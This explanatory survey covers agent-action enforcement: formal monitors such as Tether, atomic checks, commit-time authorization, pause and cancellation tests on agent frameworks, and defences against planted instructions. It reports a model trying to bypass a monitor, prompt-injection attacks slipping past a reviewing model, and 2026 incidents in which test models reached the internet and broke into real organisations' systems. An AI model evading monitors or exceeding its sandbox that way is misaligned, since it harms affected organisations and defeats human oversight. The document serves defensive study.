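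### What Tether proves and where inference can fail

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4 and proved several properties that hold for every policy in it. Adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing denial. A policy that requires another policy cannot permit what the required one forbids. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

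They also proved properties of the particular policy they used in their experiments, which has 24 rules. For a policy Π, a starting state *S*₀ and a description ψ of bad states, the theorem has the form

for every finite sequence *ā* of abstract actions, ¬ψ(exec_Π(*S*₀, *ā*)),

where exec_Π gives the state after the monitor has processed the sequence. In other words, no sequence of actions leads to a bad state. A language model wrote candidate proofs by induction on the length of the sequence, and Lean checked them. Seven guarantees hold for this policy. For example, data labelled Secret never leaves the local network, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges.

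These theorems are about abstract actions, so they apply to the real machine only if Isolate reports every relevant action, a condition Sistla and colleagues call the semantic contract. Isolate is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the Linux kernel, the tracing and file-system layers, the proxy and Lean.

Isolate can make two kinds of error, one of which is reporting a data flow that didn't happen. It works from system calls, which show that a program read a file but not what it did with the contents. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Isolate therefore assumes that it copied data between them, even when the contents are unrelated. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether may then block the agent's later work.

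A missed flow is more dangerous because the label stays too low and the monitor allows an upload it should refuse. An early version of Isolate missed hard links, which give a file a second name. To find such gaps, Sistla and colleagues generated random networks of file operations, turned each into a script that used randomly chosen Linux mechanisms, and compared the monitor's decisions on the inferred and the true actions. They also had a Gemini model try to bypass the monitor in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the errors. These tests can't rule out gaps in mechanisms that neither the generator nor the attacking model tried.

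Isolate can't follow some other effects. Tether can block access to databases and background processes entirely, but it can't trace what happens inside them. It decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in the experiments. It also can't recognise a malicious change to source code that the agent is allowed to edit.

### Tether's accuracy and overhead

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of agents that administer Linux systems and develop software. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy as additional instructions.

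| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's false alarm rate was 2.3% on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Of its 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files and seven were connections to hosts the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials justified. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files, as in the text search.

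The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether can trace every action. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but cannot interpret.

The false-alarm rate may also be too low, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much. A fair test would use tasks that played no part in that refinement. The benchmark runs were also recordings, so only the small experiment with Gemini let a blocked agent try another route.

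Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether's overhead. They say that strace slowed their experiments and suggest replacing it with a faster tracer.

As it stands, Tether couldn't enforce the shop's refund limit, because its policy language labels data but doesn't add up amounts. However, it could stop scripts from contacting the payment provider. All refunds would then have to go through the refund service, which could enforce the limit.

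### Structural mediation

The simplest way to check refunds is with a *wrapper*, a function that performs the check and then contacts the provider. This works as long as every programmer uses it. A tool that searches the source code for direct calls to the provider can catch some mistakes, but *Stop Means Stop* (2026) acknowledges that its search misses calls chosen while the program runs and calls inside third-party libraries.

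Mediation is *structural* if the system's construction leaves no other route. One way to do this is to give the credentials only to the gate. If the provider accepts refunds only with the shop's key, and only the refund service has the key, then every accepted refund has passed through the service. This argument doesn't depend on which tools the agent has, so it also covers tools the shop adds later. Assaraf describes the same principle in his interview with Help Net Security, where he says his company's agents never receive unrestricted credentials. To test the control, his team tries to reach the same forbidden outcome by different paths and counts a test as passed only if nothing changes outside.

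The shop still has to check that no copy of the key exists elsewhere and that the provider accepts no other form of login for refunds. The refund service must also offer only checked refunds. If the service attached the key to any request a tool sent, the agent could use the service to move money in other ways.

A second method is to restrict the network so that the agent's tools can reach only the gate. This also covers effects that need no credentials, such as uploading a customer list to a public website. It does not cover effects on the same machine, such as deleting a file, so the operating system has to enforce the rule for those. It also doesn't help if the gate forwards traffic to a service that can cause the effect on the agent's behalf.

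The two approaches also fail differently when someone makes a mistake. If a programmer forgets the wrapper, the new tool works and refunds go out unchecked, perhaps for months. If she forgets the gate in a structural design, the provider rejects the request or the connection fails, and she notices the first time she tries it. But this protection depends on keys and networks being configured correctly.

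### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that test environments they had thought were isolated were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests with an outside partner and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July.

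According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the models' prompts described the environment as simulated and without internet access. Anthropic reported that neither it nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about the internet connection until additional monitoring revealed it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, while Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes it to a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment.

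Google had a similar incident in May, also in an environment run by Irregular. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that a misconfiguration gave a Gemini model internet access, and it entered the systems of three companies. Google said the model stopped each time it realised the systems were real. It was good that the model stopped, but it had already crossed the boundary. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue, and that it informed the companies in late July, about two months after the Gemini tests.

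The companies' checks didn't reveal the open connection before the models used it, though the published accounts don't describe every check. The prompt's statement that there was no internet access may have made matters worse. Axios reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The testers had also assumed that a fictional target's name belonged to nobody. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the name matched a real domain because of a human mistake.

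Anthropic ran these evaluations without its public models' safeguards, which it says would have blocked the behaviour, so the isolation mattered more. A simple test could have exposed the fault. Before each run, a program inside the environment would try to reach an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed.

The shop can test its own gate in the same way. After every change to its network or keys, it can run a script in the agent's environment that tries to contact the payment provider directly. If the provider answers, the refund service is no longer the only route to it, and the shop should stop the agent until it has closed the connection.

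## Whether the action approved is the action executed

Even when the refund service is the only route to the payment provider, some time passes between its check and the payment. *Atomicity* means that the check and the effect behave as one step, with no change in between that could alter the verdict. A new delivery address, for example, would not matter because it doesn't affect the 100-euro limit.

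Without atomicity, three things can change after the service has approved a refund of 40 euros to the customer's card:

- **The arguments.** A faulty or compromised program between the check and the provider alters the amount or the account.
- **The state behind the verdict.** Another refund raises the day's total, or the customer's card on file changes.
- **The authority.** A manager who approved the refund withdraws her approval, or the approval expires.

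Comparing the outgoing request with the approved one reveals only changes to the arguments. It does not show whether the manager has withdrawn her approval, because the request can stay the same when she does.

Security researchers have long studied this problem in operating systems as "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (August 2025) gave an early account of it for agents, which often read something in one tool call and act on it in the next. They examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two calls and judged that in 56 of them, an outside change between calls could invalidate what the agent had read. In one of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, merging the reading and acting calls into a single tool cut the average interval between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. This makes a collision less likely, but merging alone doesn't make the calls atomic, because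 another program can still change the record during the shorter interval.

### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose a customer has received no refunds today, and two runs of the support agent each request 60 euros for her.

1. The check for call A reads the day's total, which is 0.
2. The check for call B reads the total, which is still 0.
3. Both checks calculate 0 + 60 ≤ 100 and return "allow".
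4. The provider pays both refunds, and the customer has 120 euros.

The decision function worked correctly, so a proof that it never allows a sum above 100 euros would still be valid. The fault is that each check ran without information about the other refund.

The service can prevent this by reserving the amount in the same step as the check. Let *p* be the sum the provider has accepted today and *r* the sum reserved for refunds still under way. For a new refund of *a* euros, the service runs a single database transaction that tests whether

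*p* + *r* + *a* ≤ 100

and, if so, adds *a* to *r*. The database must process such transactions as if they ran one after the other. Call A therefore raises *r* to 60, and call B fails because 0 + 60 + 60 is 120.

When the provider accepts a refund, the service moves the refund amount from *r* to *p*, again in one transaction. If the provider definitely declines, the service subtracts the amount from *r*. If the outcome is unknown, the service leaves the amount in *r*. Every step keeps *p* + *r* at or below 100, so the limit holds however many calls arrive at once, provided the service never sends more than it has reserved.

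Reservations can block refunds unnecessarily. If the provider declines call A after the service has refused call B, the customer gets no refund until someone tries again. The shop's guarantee counts a refund on the day the provider accepts it, so if the service reserves 60 euros at 23:59 and the provider accepts at 00:01, the refund belongs to the new day. A refund pending at midnight must therefore count towards both days until its outcome is known.

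### Approvals that no longer fit the effect

Widely used products have failed to bind approvals to actions correctly. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for such faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In five, an approval still applied after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the script the user had approved. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. In one of these, the text the user approved had left out some of the command's arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across products.

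Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization* in a preprint first posted in July 2026 and later revised. It requires that, at the moment an effect becomes durable, at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that effect. A justification has up to five parts. The table shows what these parts could be if the shop required a manager's approval for a 60-euro refund.

| Part | What it establishes | Example |
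|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve the effect has done so, and the approval still stands | The manager's approval of this refund |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The order record is still at version 7, the version the manager read |
| Dependencies | The necessary earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has received the kettle |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The refund number, account and operation match, as does a digital fingerprint of the full request |
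| Eligibility | This run of the agent may still act | Nobody has cancelled the run |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding, while the policy decides which of the other parts a given effect requires.

All parts must come from the same justification. Suppose the manager gives approval 3 when the order record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and she gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 still stands, but it was for version 7. A program that checks each part separately would find a standing approval (number 3) and a current version (from number 4) and let the refund through, even though no standing approval is based on version 8.

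In logical notation, the faulty check tests

∀ part ∃ justification: the part is valid,

whereas commit-time authorization requires

∃ justification ∀ part: the part is valid.

To enforce this, each signed claim includes a reference to the justification it belongs to. The rule still allows legitimate alternatives, so if a second manager has given a complete approval for version 8, the refund can proceed even though the first manager withdrew theirs.

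### How commit-time authorization works

Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, sits in front of the *sink*, the component that makes an effect durable. A protected action goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes the action and may pass along the identifiers of possible justifications. It can't create or alter the claims in them.
2. A trusted adapter fetches the signed claims from the services that own the facts, such as the approval service and the order database.
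3. CommitGate checks the signatures, compares the claims with the current state and selects the first justification that is complete and valid.
4. The sink checks again, in the same transaction as the write.

The last step is necessary because the manager could withdraw her approval just after CommitGate checks it. But the sink can do this only if it controls all the facts. If a separate service stores the approvals, the sink's transaction can't stop that service from changing them.

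In that case, the approval service issues a single-use reservation of permission. The reservation specifies the approval, the exact effect, the version of the record, an expiry time and a number that the sink will accept only once. The sink uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the write.

The sink can then act without asking the approval service again, but withdrawals take effect later. If the manager withdraws her approval after the service has issued the reservation, the refund can still go through until the reservation expires. With a lifetime of τ and clocks that are each off by at most ε, the delay can be as long as τ + 2ε. A shorter lifetime reduces the delay but causes more reservations to expire before legitimate actions finish.

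### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to check theorems about a mathematical model of this design. The main theorem is that if every write goes through the sink, and the sink checks and writes in one indivisible step, then every write in any sequence of events has a complete and valid justification when it happens. Another theorem is that each reservation works at most once and only for the effect it names.

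A stronger result is that the approval behind each write was given for the current version of the record. It requires the services to issue honest claims, never reuse an identifier, and take the version from the record of the approval. Santos-Grueiro's two prototypes with separate approval services don't meet the first requirement, so the result doesn't apply to them.

The model does not cover the services' Python code, crash recovery or policy changes. It also cannot be used to check whether a policy includes every relevant fact. If the shop forgets to list the warehouse's confirmation as a dependency, the sink will correctly enforce a policy that allows payment for kettles that have not been returned. Of the 139 theorems, 20 are counterexamples that show such limits. One shows that an unauthorised write can occur if the sink still relies on an earlier selection after a withdrawal.

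### Tests of commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro ran four defences on three small services, testing each defence with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions. Without a defence, all 12 unauthorised actions took effect. Rechecking the resource just before the write still let nine through. CommitGate with an atomic sink stopped all 12 and allowed every authorised action, as did an atomic sink that made all the checks itself. The final atomic check therefore prevented the unauthorised actions, while CommitGate mainly supplies code that different services can share and reports which evidence is missing.

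Another study, by Santos-Grueiro, tested LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. LangChain's approval component pauses a tool call until a person approves it. In the version tested, LangChain then ran the tool without rereading the approval or the record. Santos-Grueiro had five models work on tickets and changed the relevant facts while calls were waiting. Across 23 runs, 28 writes were waiting when the facts changed, and LangChain carried out all 28 without valid authority. In matching runs, the adapter for commit-time authorization refused all 28. A separate program, written without CommitGate's code, used the owners' logs to decide which writes had authority.

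A more careful model would not have helped, because the model had no turn between the change and the execution. Models could still recover after a refusal. Four of the five always reread the ticket, and together they then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models sent together two writes that a person had approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write changed the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain executed the second write, while the protected path refused it. The person may have wanted both changes, so whether the refusal is desirable depends on the policy. Tying approvals to the whole record also caused refusals when somebody changed a field the agent had never read.

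Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models stop acting once an approval is withdrawn if the prompt tells them to act only while it stands. Without notice of the withdrawal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks with an unauthorised effect, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. Notices are useful because they keep the agent from attempting a forbidden action, but a manager can withdraw her approval after the last notice has gone out.

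CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. The complete path took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Simultaneous writes to the same record were a much bigger drawback than the added time. When 16 processes tried at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version the other 15 depended on.

This makes record versions a poor basis for the refund limit. Two simultaneous refunds of 40 euros add up to 80 and are both allowed, but a version check would refuse one of them. The shop should instead use the premise "enough of the limit remains" and reserve the amount of each refund, so that both can go through.

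### AID-Guard's three checkpoints

An atomic sink is harder to build when the effect happens at another company. The shop's database and the payment provider's database don't normally share transactions, so the shop can't check its ledger and move the money in one step. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, designed a protocol that states what a system can still guarantee in this case. The user first approves a list of permitted effects, and each request then passes three checkpoints:

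1. **Binding.** AID-Guard ties the request it has evaluated to a single transaction and to the session that asked for it.
2. **Issuing.** It uses up the user's confirmation, if the policy requires one, reserves one use from a quota and issues a single-use permit. All of this happens in one database transaction, so two requests can't take the same last use.
3. **Claiming.** The component that holds the provider's credentials claims the permit. Only one claim can succeed.

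Each checkpoint rereads the facts that may have changed, including whether the user's approval is still active. AID-Guard then loads the stored request and sends it unchanged, ignoring any later version from the agent. If the authorisation depends on data at the provider, such as the current version of a document, the provider must enforce that condition when it acts.

The issuing step is like the reservation for the refund limit, but it counts uses instead of euros. A quota of three refunds doesn't limit their total unless the approval also caps each refund. To enforce its rule, the shop would have to reserve the amount in that transaction.

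### Atomic and non-atomic providers

In AID-Guard's *atomic* profile, one transaction claims the permit, makes the change at the provider, counts it against the quota and records the outcome. A withdrawal comes either before this transaction and prevents the change, or after it and is too late. This profile could suit an internal service that keeps its data in the same database as the permits.

The non-atomic profile is for providers that can recognise a repeated request. AID-Guard first runs a transaction that uses up the permit and stores the request as a submitted attempt. It contacts the provider only afterwards, with a key that identifies the attempt. If the same request arrives twice, the provider returns the first result without acting again, and it refuses any request that reuses the key with different contents.

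In this profile, withdrawing approval prevents the effect only if it happens before AID-Guard stores the attempt. If the manager changes her mind one second later, the customer may still receive the money. The shop should therefore guarantee only that the approval was valid when the refund service recorded the attempt, not that it was still valid when the provider paid. AID-Guard can also submit requests to providers that fit neither profile, but it won't automatically retry a request whose outcome is unknown.

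Tong and colleagues support these properties with proof sketches rather than machine-checked proofs. They also ran 210 trials in the test mode of the payment company Stripe, including repeated, conflicting and valid requests. Every trial had the outcome they had specified in advance. To simulate a fully compromised agent, they submitted 44 attacks directly. All 44 succeeded without protection, and none succeeded with AID-Guard, which also allowed 44 matching legitimate requests.

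Ordinary agents completed fewer harmless tasks under the strict settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 48 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, and Qwen3 Max went from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures came from agents using a permitted function with arguments that did not match the approved ones. The researchers had taken the approved calls from the benchmark's own solutions, so an agent that solved a task in another way could fail. In a separate run, DeepSeek completed 12 tasks with exact single-use approvals and 22 with looser approvals that allowed three uses, and still no attack succeeded.

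The prototype is also slow. Successful requests took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without AID-Guard. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to repeated checks and writing each step to disk, and they do not claim low latency.

### What a person approved and what leaves the browser

Human approval adds another source of error, because a person approves what the screen shows. An agent that uses a web browser may describe a button by its label, "Save draft", when pressing it transfers money. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this problem and changes made to the request after approval.

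Before the agent submits a form, the user's browser reads the form's actual contents, including hidden fields. It then displays the action, destination, recipient and amount on a card in its own interface, where the web page can't alter them. Neither the language model nor the page writes this description. The card also warns the user if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in their original instruction.

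After she approves, the browser records the recipient and amount. Just before sending the request, the browser compares these values with those in the request. If they differ, it stops the request and shows the card again. The comparison ignores differences in spaces and capital letters and converts amounts to a common form. The conversion needs care, since a rule that dropped the decimal point would treat 20.00 and 2000 as equal.

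The protection covers only the fields the browser compares. Irshad and colleagues name the recipient and amount in one passage and add the type of action and the destination in another. The comparison would miss a change to another field, such as the text of a message, or a change outside the request, such as a drop in the user's spending limit after she approved.

They tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with five models and a total of 293 trials.

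| Approval step | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Conventional prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program played the user and rejected every action that the card marked as high-risk, so the 0% shows that the card flagged the attacks, not that a tired or hurried person would have noticed. The comparison before sending depends less on the assumption that users heed the card. In one scenario, the page showed the correct recipient until the user approved, then replaced it. The attack succeeded with a conventional prompt, but the browser stopped the attack when it compared the values. Irshad and colleagues leave a systematic test of such changes to future work.

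### Holding effects until more is known

A check close to an action's effect works only if someone can already tell whether the action is acceptable. Hempel and colleagues give an example in which this becomes clear only later. An agent sets up a software project by following an online guide, which includes installing a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The script might be malicious, but many projects use such scripts, so blocking them all would prevent legitimate work.

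Their system, KAIROS, can hold such an effect instead of allowing or refusing it:

1. The agent writes the script. KAIROS puts it in a staging area, a copy of the project that only the agent can see.
2. The agent continues as if the script were in place and saves a new version of the code.
3. The script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy refuses this request.
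4. A decision-maker, either a person or a separate language model, reviews what has happened and discards the script. The real project never contained it.

If the script had been harmless, KAIROS would have released it into the real project. Like the edit automata described earlier, KAIROS can wait for later events before it decides, so it can enforce more policies than blocking alone. The decision-maker rules only on effects the policy leaves open and can't override a refusal.

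How KAIROS holds an effect depends on what the agent needs next. File changes go into the staging area. If the agent only needs to know that a request succeeded, KAIROS holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, such as the contents of a web page, KAIROS can't hold the request and has to decide whether to allow it before sending it. KAIROS also doesn't hold the agent's replies to the person who set the task.

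Holding actions for review instead of refusing them mainly preserves useful work. On AgentDojo, Hempel and colleagues compared KAIROS with a strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve by itself. About the same share of attacks succeeded against both, but the strict version completed 42.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% for KAIROS. These results come from simulated tools connected through an adapter, not from the virtual machine in which KAIROS is meant to run. In another test, an attacker rewrote the planted instructions over several rounds to get past the defence. Of these attacks, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that got past KAIROS were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model mistook the attacker's text in that document for the user's wishes.

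The reviewing model increased the use of tokens, the units of text that models process, by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. In the virtual machine, interception added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Holding back an effect can also disrupt the agent's plans, since later steps may depend on it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack with KAIROS, compared with a published figure of 55.5% without a defence.

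If KAIROS later refuses an effect, it can discard the staged files but can't erase the stand-in reply from the model's context, so it has to tell the agent that the effect never took place. Suppose the shop held a refund and gave its agent the reply "accepted". The monitor would have to decide on the refund before the agent could e-mail the customer that her money was on its way, because the e-mail would repeat the false reply to someone outside the system.

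Holding an action also lengthens the time between when the agent proposes it and when it takes effect. A refund of 60 euros may be within the limit when the agent proposes it but exceed it ten minutes later, after another run has paid out 50 euros. The refund service must therefore either reserve the 60 euros when the hold begins or check the limit again in the step that releases the payment.

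## Whether a pause, rejection or cancellation stops the effects

Holding a refund for a manager's approval helps only if everything she may want to prevent also waits for her decision. Suppose a shop requires her approval for refunds above 50 euros. The agent proposes a 60-euro refund and, in the same turn, an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The harness holds the refund and asks the manager. If it sends the e-mail before she decides, she can still reject the refund, but the shop will already have promised the customer the money.

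*Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 study by independent researcher Sajjad Khan, tests whether agent frameworks prevent effects during a pause and after a rejection, cancellation or timeout. Agent frameworks are the libraries developers use to build harnesses.

### The four clauses

Khan states what an operator would expect from a stop in four clauses:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated effects happens.
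2. An effect that a person has rejected never happens.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, each effect happens at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen the cancellation or timeout of a run, no further effect of that run happens.

He applies the clauses at the commit point, so a tool may keep computing after a cancellation as long as it doesn't send the payment. All four are safety properties, so none requires that an approved refund ever reach the customer.

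The frameworks' makers don't promise these clauses in any specification. Khan infers them from feature names, practitioners' guides and documentation. LangGraph, for example, offers a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch. He therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the makers to say which are bugs.

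### Tests on six frameworks

Each test is the smallest workflow that can violate a clause. Ordinary functions replace the model, so the workflow runs the same way every time. At the commit point, the function that represents the effect adds a line to a log. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation, such as a new log line while the run waits for approval. Tests like these can show that a failure exists and what causes it, but not how often it occurs in practice.

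| Framework and version | 1. Pause | 2. Rejection | 3. Resume | 4. Cancellation | 4. Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) 1.2.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails for threads, holds for async tools | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails for threads | Holds |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails for threads, holds for async tools | Fails |
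| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails for threads, holds for async tools | Holds for async tools, refuses timeouts on others |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate | No gate | Not tested | Fails for threads | Reports the timeout only after the effect |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails for async tools | Fails |

The failures in the first two columns have the same cause. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, an effect on a parallel branch happened during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. Khan calls this a *sibling leak*. He doesn't count CrewAI, because its human-input feature asks for feedback only after the tool has run. The five frameworks represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. Khan got the same results in at least three computing environments.

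### How an effect escapes the pause

LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and branches in the same round run side by side. An approval step pauses its own branch, and LangGraph starts no further rounds, but the other branches finish the current one. Khan confirmed this with 1,000 random workflows that each contained one approval step:

- All 577 parallel effects in the same round as the approval step happened during the pause.
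- None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later round did.
- None of the 363 effects that came after the approval step on its own branch did.

A refund that comes after its own approval step therefore waits, but anything running alongside that step, like the shop's e-mail, still takes effect. The manager couldn't prevent this by deciding faster, because the effect happens before LangGraph returns control to the program that could deliver her decision.

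Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. It can hold the other branches' effects until every approval in the round is settled, which gives up some parallelism. It can let those effects happen without waiting. Or it can require permission from a separate component just before each effect happens. The framework's maker could build that component into the framework, so the argument doesn't show that it has to be an outside product.

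The failures on resume come from a different design decision. Both versions of LangGraph restart a paused step from its beginning. If one step pays a refund and then asks the manager to approve a voucher, her approval restarts the step, which pays the refund again. LangGraph's documentation mentions the restart. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Khan also tested Temporal, a workflow engine that developers often recommend for such problems. Temporal didn't repeat an effect on resume because it records the result of each completed action. It let a parallel effect happen during a pause, but its documentation doesn't imply that a pause would prevent this.

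### Cancellation depends on how the tool is written

Python can interrupt an *async* function, which regularly yields control while it waits, but it can't safely interrupt a thread that is busy with a blocking call. Whether cancelling a refund tool stops it may therefore depend on which style its programmer chose, and the operator can't see which one it was. In JavaScript, even an async tool ran to completion after the framework had confirmed the cancellation.

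*Nexus* (2026) tests cancellation in an execution system for agents. A task with twelve stages wrote one record per stage, and the researchers requested cancellation after the third stage. When the system checked for cancellation before each write, the task stopped after the third stage every time. Without the check, the task completed all twelve stages, and eight or nine of the writes came after the system had answered the cancellation request.

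A harness can at least report accurately what a cancellation achieved. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a cancel function with three possible results: the cancellation succeeded, the framework interrupted the agent immediately because it had not reached a safe stopping point in time, or the agent had already finished. An operator who gets the third result knows she has to look for effects.

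*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets a weaker requirement, that no new tool or model request starts after a stop. Joshi checked a desktop harness he had built against 30 such requirements. It failed the one on stopping, although his notes recorded a passing test for the central part of that requirement. Even a harness that met it could violate the fourth clause, because a tool that started before the stop can still send a payment afterwards.

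### How often the leak occurs

When a model plans the work, a sibling leak can occur only if the model proposes several calls in one turn. Khan wrote ten tasks that each combined one consequential action with two harmless lookups, and gave them to five models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the consequential action together with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it requested the action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

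The other three models almost never did so when he reached them through a shared gateway. But they didn't combine calls there even when nothing consequential was available, so the low rates don't indicate caution. Through other providers, Llama 3.3 combined the calls in 8% of cases, a newer Gemini model in 2% and a newer DeepSeek model in none. The two models with the highest rates, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

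Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tended to make them combine the calls. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential effect happened during the approval pause: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model combined the calls, the effect happened during the pause.

That rate was perfect because he put the approval step on one branch of the workflow and the consequential effect on another. If the approval had come directly before the consequential call, it would have held that call, and only the lookups would have run. The 215 runs show that an approval on one branch doesn't stop an effect on another, but they don't measure how often a correctly placed approval fails.

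A more realistic danger is a turn with two consequential calls, only one of which needs approval, such as the shop's refund and e-mail. To see how common this is, Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Of these, 71 contained a consequential call, and none of the 71 also contained a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential call, while Claude always requested them one at a time.

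Whether a model requests several consequential actions at once depends on the task as well as the model. Khan wrote five tasks that each called for two consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a colleague, and GPT-4o requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are also common in τ-bench, whose own solutions include at least two consequential actions in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

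Khan also found 13 relevant incidents that users had reported in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work that ran again after a resume, two concern cancellation, and five concern several approvals pending at once. None of those five describes an effect that happened while somebody was deciding whether to approve, so the sibling leak has no confirmed case outside his tests. Users might not notice such a leak, and Khan treats the 13 as a minimum.

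### Fixes and later releases

LangGraph's maintainers filed an issue of their own about parallel approvals. If a step has two approvals pending, it runs again after the first answer, because LangGraph doesn't store which answer belongs to which request. They merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but according to Khan, the general problem was still open in July. He also reported that a crash while LangGraph saves its progress can make it repeat a completed task. Several other developers reproduced that fault on different operating systems, and there are three proposed fixes.

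Later tests by other researchers looked at a different question. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, examined whether frameworks carry out approved actions as well as suppress rejected ones. They did not repeat the test for sibling leaks, but they did find other ways in which a decision fails to control the effect:

- CrewAI 1.15.37 suppressed all 672 rejected effects but also dropped 336 of 672 approved ones, because it failed to reschedule them after a pause.
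- Google's ADK 2.14.0 lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply.
- In Agno 3.1.12, a user withdrew an approved bank transfer in a follow-up message, and the framework made the transfer before it processed the message.

Deng and colleagues also ran 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In four of them, the protected action happened even after the user chose "Reject". Three of these did not check the user's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, which wrote the status "Approved". These are mistakes in the workflows, and a framework that paused perfectly would not have prevented them.

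### SoundGate

Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask for permission before it causes an effect. With each request, the tool sends an identifier for the run, a key for the effect and a note of whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate goes through these questions in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
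3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

The tool contacts the payment provider only after a release. If a thread keeps running after its run is cancelled and then tries to pay, the first check refuses the payment. If LangGraph repeats a step after a resume, the next check refuses the second refund.

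All of this depends on complete mediation, since SoundGate can't hold an effect that doesn't go through it. The Python code that connects a tool to SoundGate is 22 lines long, but finding every tool that needs it can take much longer than writing it. Khan also ran the five Python frameworks in an environment where the operating system blocked all network connections except the one to SoundGate.

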